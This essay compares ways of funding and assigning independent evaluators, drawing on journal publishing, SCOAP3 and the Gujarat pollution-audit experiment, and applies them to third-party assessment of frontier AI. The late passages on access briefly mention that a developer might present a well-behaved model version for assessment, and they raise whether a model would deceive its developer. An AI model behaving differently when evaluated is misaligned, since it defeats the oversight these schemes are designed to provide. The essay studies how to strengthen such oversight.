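In 2023 the biology journal *eLife* began charging authors (initially $2,000) when its editors sent a paper out for review, and it stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review. It publishes each reviewed paper with the reviews and a short assessment, which can call the evidence "inadequate". The journal keeps the fee however harsh the assessment, much as an AI evaluator does, although it can still earn more by sending more papers to review. Clarivate then declined to keep indexing all of the journal's papers in Web of Science, and *eLife* lost its impact factor in 2025. Authors whose employers insist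 on an impact factor now have a reason to publish elsewhere. A better way of paying the evaluator can therefore fail because the people who use its verdicts want a simple yes or no.

In diamond open access, neither authors nor readers pay, and universities, scientific societies or governments cover the costs. *The OA Diamond Journals Study* (Bosman, Frantsvåg and colleagues, 2021) estimated that there were between 17,000 and 29,000 such journals, most of them very small. They earn no fees from accepting papers, but they also have very little money. About 60% relied on volunteers, and only just over 40% said they broke even. An editor may also find it awkward to reject a paper by a colleague at the university that hosts the journal.

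Subscribe to Open can fund open access to journals without changing who pays. Libraries renew their subscriptions, and if enough of them do, the publisher makes that year's articles free to everyone. Otherwise, the articles stay behind a paywall, so each library has a reason to keep paying rather than count on free access. Annual Reviews, a nonprofit publisher, began testing the model in 2020 and extended it to all its journals in 2023. Under this model, a publisher earns nothing extra by accepting another paper, but the arrangement needs renewing every year, and a library with a shrinking budget may cancel in the hope that the others will pay.

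### SCOAP3 and the research funders

The largest pool is SCOAP3, the Sponsoring Consortium for Open Access Publishing in Particle Physics. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, runs the consortium, which has paid for articles since 2014. Publishers bid a price per article, and those that won contracts cut their subscription prices. Libraries in more than 40 countries put the savings into the pool, with each country's share depending on how many papers its physicists publish. CERN then pays the publishers, so authors and readers pay nothing. The consortium has covered about 90% of the field's new journal articles since the American Physical Society's journals joined in 2018.

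SCOAP3 still pays by the article, so a journal in the pool can still profit from accepting more papers. But the journal now faces one large buyer that negotiates the price, sees every journal's output and can leave a journal out of the next contract. An author who wants a quick acceptance has no reason to do any of these things.

Particle physics was an unusually easy field to organise. A few journals published most of the work, CERN had the standing to bring the libraries together, and physicists already read one another's papers on a free preprint server. Frontier AI has even fewer payers, but it has no institution with CERN's standing to bring them together.

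Research funders can also refuse to pay author fees. The Gates Foundation stopped paying them in January 2025 and now requires the researchers it supports to post their papers as preprints. Researchers can still publish in a journal that charges if they find the money elsewhere. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out five options for limiting its payments and planned to bring in a limit from January 2026. The strictest would have ended its payments for publication altogether. Another would have capped them at $2,000 per paper, and a variant would have raised the cap to $3,000 for journals that pay their reviewers.

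A flat cap on fees could harm strict journals more than lax ones. In the earlier example, the journal that accepted 10% of submissions had to charge $2,300, which is over the NIH's lower cap, while the one that accepted half needed only $700. Letting journals charge more if they pay reviewers corrects for this only crudely. A body that bought AI assessments would face the same problem, since a low price limit would favour evaluators that test quickly.

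### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on changing how an evaluator is chosen and paid. Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator.

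The rules already included several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor that filed a false report. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. A factory that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity. Yet auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of sampling and laboratory analysis, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

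The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles, and ran through 2009 and 2010. About half carried on as before. For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Factories outside the scheme reported paying about 24,000 on average.
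- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

To measure false reporting under the old system, the colleges also made repeat visits to some of the factories that had kept it. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings there falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of readings over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they looked plausible and were unlikely to attract attention.

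The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution in the factories they had been assigned to, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The improvement was incomplete, since readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the scheme than at the others. Part of this gap comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, and nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, the factories that the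 regulator punished most severely. More honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, because 473 factories were too few to test each one separately. The changes also depend on one another. If factories had kept the right to choose, auditors paid from a pool would still have competed to please them. If nobody had repeated the readings, auditors could have collected the higher fee and still invented numbers or taken bribes.

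Some evidence hints at the effects of the scheme's individual parts. Reported pollution at factories in the scheme fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at factories outside the scheme, perhaps because they began to expect checks there too. Neither finding comes from a randomised comparison, but both suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered, so the Gujarat results do not prove that pooled payment works on its own.

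The experiment also provides little evidence about who should fund the pool, because the researchers had raised the money themselves and no polluter could threaten to stop contributing.

The regulator was impressed enough to change its rules in 2015. J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the new guidelines require auditors to be assigned at random. Its announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, adds that someone must double-check the auditors' work. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator also adopted a fee set in advance. The reforms seem affordable, as Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the full cost, including what factories spent on cleaning up, at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300.

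Copying the scheme for AI would be harder, mainly because a pollution reading has a true value that someone can check with a second visit, whereas two good evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. A bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator could then reward both for giving the conventional answer. It would be safer to base the bonus on finding planted flaws, because whoever planted them knows what is there to find.

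Evaluators might also need assignments longer than the annual draw allows. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Learning how a frontier developer trains and monitors its models probably takes at least as long.

### Proposals for AI

Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of funding other than the developer: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in sensitive work, and a levy on the whole industry. They don't recommend one because there is so little evidence about which would work. But they say someone other than the company must pay for the most demanding audits, at their third assurance level, where auditors monitor the company continuously for years.

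They also wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The year is nearly over, and the pooled fund that Anthropic says it would prefer does not exist, though there are some detailed ideas for one.

| Arrangement | Who puts in the money | Who picks the evaluator | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Clearinghouse | By not opting in |
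| AI Assessment Fund | Mainly developers, perhaps with donors | Fund | By not contributing, unless a law requires it |
| Insurance | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer | By going uninsured or changing insurer |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Institute does the work itself | By refusing access, where the law allows |

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a new federal body that would set minimum standards and accredit private audit firms that met them. Developers that joined would pay the clearinghouse a fee. When a developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign an accredited firm, chosen to avoid conflicts of interest. The firm would do the technical work under government oversight.

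This plan is the closest of them to Gujarat, because it takes both the payment and the choice away from the developer. In the memo, steady funding is also meant to bring new firms into the market, which would make the assignments less predictable. The plan's weak point is that joining is optional. A developer that expects a harsh audit has the most to gain by staying out, so the scheme would need a strong incentive to join. For instance, government buyers could accept only models that had gone through it.

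Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that the industry set up the pool. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, define who qualifies as an assessor, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Assessors could report attempts to interfere through a protected channel, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions.

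Linking contributions to spending is sensible because the fund would grow with the industry. But capital spending is an awkward measure. A developer that builds its own data centres has high capital spending, while one that rents computing power from a cloud company may have very little. The fund could instead charge a percentage of all spending on computing.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, could bring together the founders of the assessment body and provide its first money. That may be the quickest way to start, but developers would be writing the rules for the body that judges them. Koivula and Tlaie's model is Germany's TÜV inspection system, which began after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865 and a group of businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Those businessmen had a strong reason to want strict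 inspections if they worked near their own boilers. A developer has less reason to be strict about harm that would fall mostly on other people.

Developers could start a voluntary fund on the model of Subscribe to Open. Each could promise to pay only if, say, five of the six largest did the same. None would then have to worry about paying for scrutiny that most of its rivals escaped. The threshold should be below six so that no single company can block the fund by refusing.

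### Insurers and government institutes

Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals" for auditors, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. This has worked well in car insurance. American insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which buys cars from dealers and crashes them. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the car's front corner hits a barrier. Of the first 11 models tested, three earned one of the top two ratings. The carmakers had not commissioned the test and could not choose a more lenient tester.

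An insurer, though, cares only about losses it would have to pay for. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, a $5 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $500 million one. So the insurer will pay to find common, moderately expensive failures but has little reason to search for rare catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Some insurers have been moving to exclude harm from AI from their policies altogether.

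Developers would also choose their insurers. If one insurer demanded a thorough audit and another accepted a brief one at a similar premium, opinion shopping would move from auditors to insurers. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will offer lower premiums to well-assessed companies, but admit that this requires clear laws on who pays for harm. Developers will not need much insurance until they expect to pay for the damage their models cause.

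A government institute avoids both of these problems because it needs no fee and uses its own staff. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It could test models itself, particularly when the work involves classified information or a developer's most sensitive secrets, and leave reviews of management and security to private firms.

An institute could also repeat a random sample of private assessments, as engineering colleges did with factory audits in Gujarat. The colleges were licensed to audit a different class of factory, so they were not competing for the work they checked. The institute would likewise have no clients to win or lose. Checking a sample would take fewer staff than testing every model and would put pressure on every evaluator, as long as the institute had the same access as the evaluators.

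### What a levy would cost

Brundage and colleagues give rough price estimates, which they describe as very uncertain. A basic assessment lasting a few weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper one lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and continuous assessment might cost several million dollars a year.

Suppose that a levy paid for continuous assessment of six developers, plus four basic assessments of new models at each. With invented but plausible figures within these ranges, the annual bill would look like this:

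| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Continuous assessment of six developers, at $5 million each | $30 million |
| Twenty-four basic assessments, at $500,000 each | $12 million |
| Repeat checks, at a fifth of the cost of the above | $8.4 million |
| Accreditation, assignment and administration | $5.6 million |
| **Total** | **$56 million** |

If the six developers together spent $400 billion a year on AI, a levy of 0.014%, or 14 cents per $1,000, would cover this. The 0.05% that Koivula and Tlaie propose would raise $200 million, more than three times the amount needed.

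The estimates could easily be too low. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture alone comes to about $200 million a year, though some of that will build capacity that others might use. If each of the six developers needed that much assessment, the bill would be $1.2 billion and the levy 0.3% of their spending. Although that would be a large sum for evaluators, it would still be a small one for developers, so cost is a poor reason to reject a levy.

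A levy would also make the largest developers subsidise the smallest. A developer responsible for $10 billion of the $400 billion would pay $1.4 million and receive at least $7 million worth of assessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an expensive assurance process could shut out smaller firms, and this subsidy would help with that problem. Desai runs a company that sells such assurance and so has an interest in a wide market, but the concern is reasonable. A levy could exempt small developers from paying while still requiring them to be assessed.

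### Large payers and political control

A pool protects evaluators from a developer only if the developer cannot control the pool. Suppose one company accounted for 40% of the spending in the example and so paid $22.4 million of the $56 million. If the scheme were voluntary, the company could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a report. The pool's managers might then quietly give that company's assessments to gentler evaluators.

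This would be worse than one developer pressuring one evaluator, because every evaluator might depend on the same pool. Brundage and colleagues report that in other professions, a client becomes a concern when it provides about 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A pool could easily provide most of an evaluator's income. Evaluators funded by donations, such as METR, would still be useful because they could criticise the pool and the evaluators it pays.

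If the levy were compulsory, developers could not threaten to leave. A voluntary pool would benefit from a reserve, and one equal to a year's budget would cover the loss of the 40% payer for two and a half years. Developers should have few or no seats on the board, however much they pay. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. A board full of developers would probably make that mistake, because it would decide which questions to fund.

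A compulsory levy funds the PCAOB, the board that oversees American company auditors. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Funding* sets out the original plan, which charged listed companies worth more than $25 million and investment companies worth more than $250 million. With thousands of payers, no single company has much influence over the board. An AI levy would have only a handful of payers, so the largest developers would still have some influence, if only through lobbying.

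The government can still put pressure on such a body. The PCAOB's fee cannot exceed its budgeted expenses, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve both the fee and the budget (Federal Register, 2012). In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision.

An overseer can also change its approach while its funding continues. *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council* (Bramwell, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the board was considering spending less effort on inspecting particular audits and more on grading firms' systems of quality control. This may be a good use of its staff, but Gujarat is a reason for caution, because the checks there repeated actual readings and were not limited to reviewing whether the auditor had sound procedures.

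The clearinghouse would face the same pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss agency leaders, have weakened the independence of federal agencies. It concludes that private auditors should do the testing under federal oversight. But a president who could control an agency might also control the body that accredits and assigns the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members of an oversight board. That would make it harder for any one government to capture the board, although persuading governments to share the power could take years.

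### When the draw picks the wrong evaluator

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because the auditors were interchangeable. The regulator had certified them all to take the same kinds of measurement, and between 34 and 42 firms were active each year. AI evaluators have different specialties, so a random draw could assign biologists to inspect a company's computer security.

The simplest answer is to choose at random from evaluators that are accredited for the task and have no serious conflicts of interest. But there may be very few. If five organisations could test a model for biological risks and two had ties to the developer, only three would remain, and the developer could probably guess what each would say. Random choice would still help, because no evaluator could improve its chances of being picked by pleasing the developer. If only one organisation were qualified, the pool would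 have to appoint it and rely on repeat checks.

A purely random draw would also remove a reason to do good work, since the best evaluator would get no more business than the worst. Gujarat dealt with this through repeat readings and bonuses. An AI pool could instead give evaluators better odds in the next draw if they found more planted flaws. It should not do the same for problems found in real models, because that would reward false alarms.

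An evaluator that spends three years at one developer will understand it far better than a newcomer would, but its staff will also make friends there, which could make them less impartial. The pool could replace half the team each year, or appoint a second evaluator to review the first one's most important conclusions. Either would add to the bill, but the example suggests developers could afford it.

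### Access remains with the developer

A pool can hire an evaluator, but it cannot make a developer give the evaluator access to its systems. The crash-test institute avoids this problem because anyone can buy a car, whereas a model that its developer uses only in-house is not for sale.

Legal compulsion is not enough on its own. Gujarat's factories faced closure if they filed no audit, yet around 30% filed none in each year of the experiment, both inside and outside the scheme. Some had closed or had a plausible claim to be exempt, and others took the risk. Factories also knew when the auditor would visit, so they could run their cleaning equipment that day. Only the repeat visits were unannounced. An AI developer might similarly prepare a well-behaved version of a model for assessment, so an evaluator would need to make unannounced checks that it matched the one in use.

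The developer may also try to control what the evaluator assesses. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a broader endorsement. Pooled payment would not prevent this if the developer still wrote the terms of the assessment. The pool should set the scope before it assigns an evaluator, and let the evaluator widen the scope if something worrying turns up.

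The pool's contract with each developer should also state what access the evaluator will get and what happens if the developer refuses. Developers should provide access free of charge, as under the EU's Code of Practice, because otherwise some of the levy would go back to the companies that paid it. At a minimum, the evaluator should be allowed to report every refusal, and the pool should keep paying it while the dispute lasts. An evaluator that quits over poor access now may lose its fee and its chance to return. Guaranteed pay would let it wait, though it would still need a regulator or an important customer to make the developer grant access.
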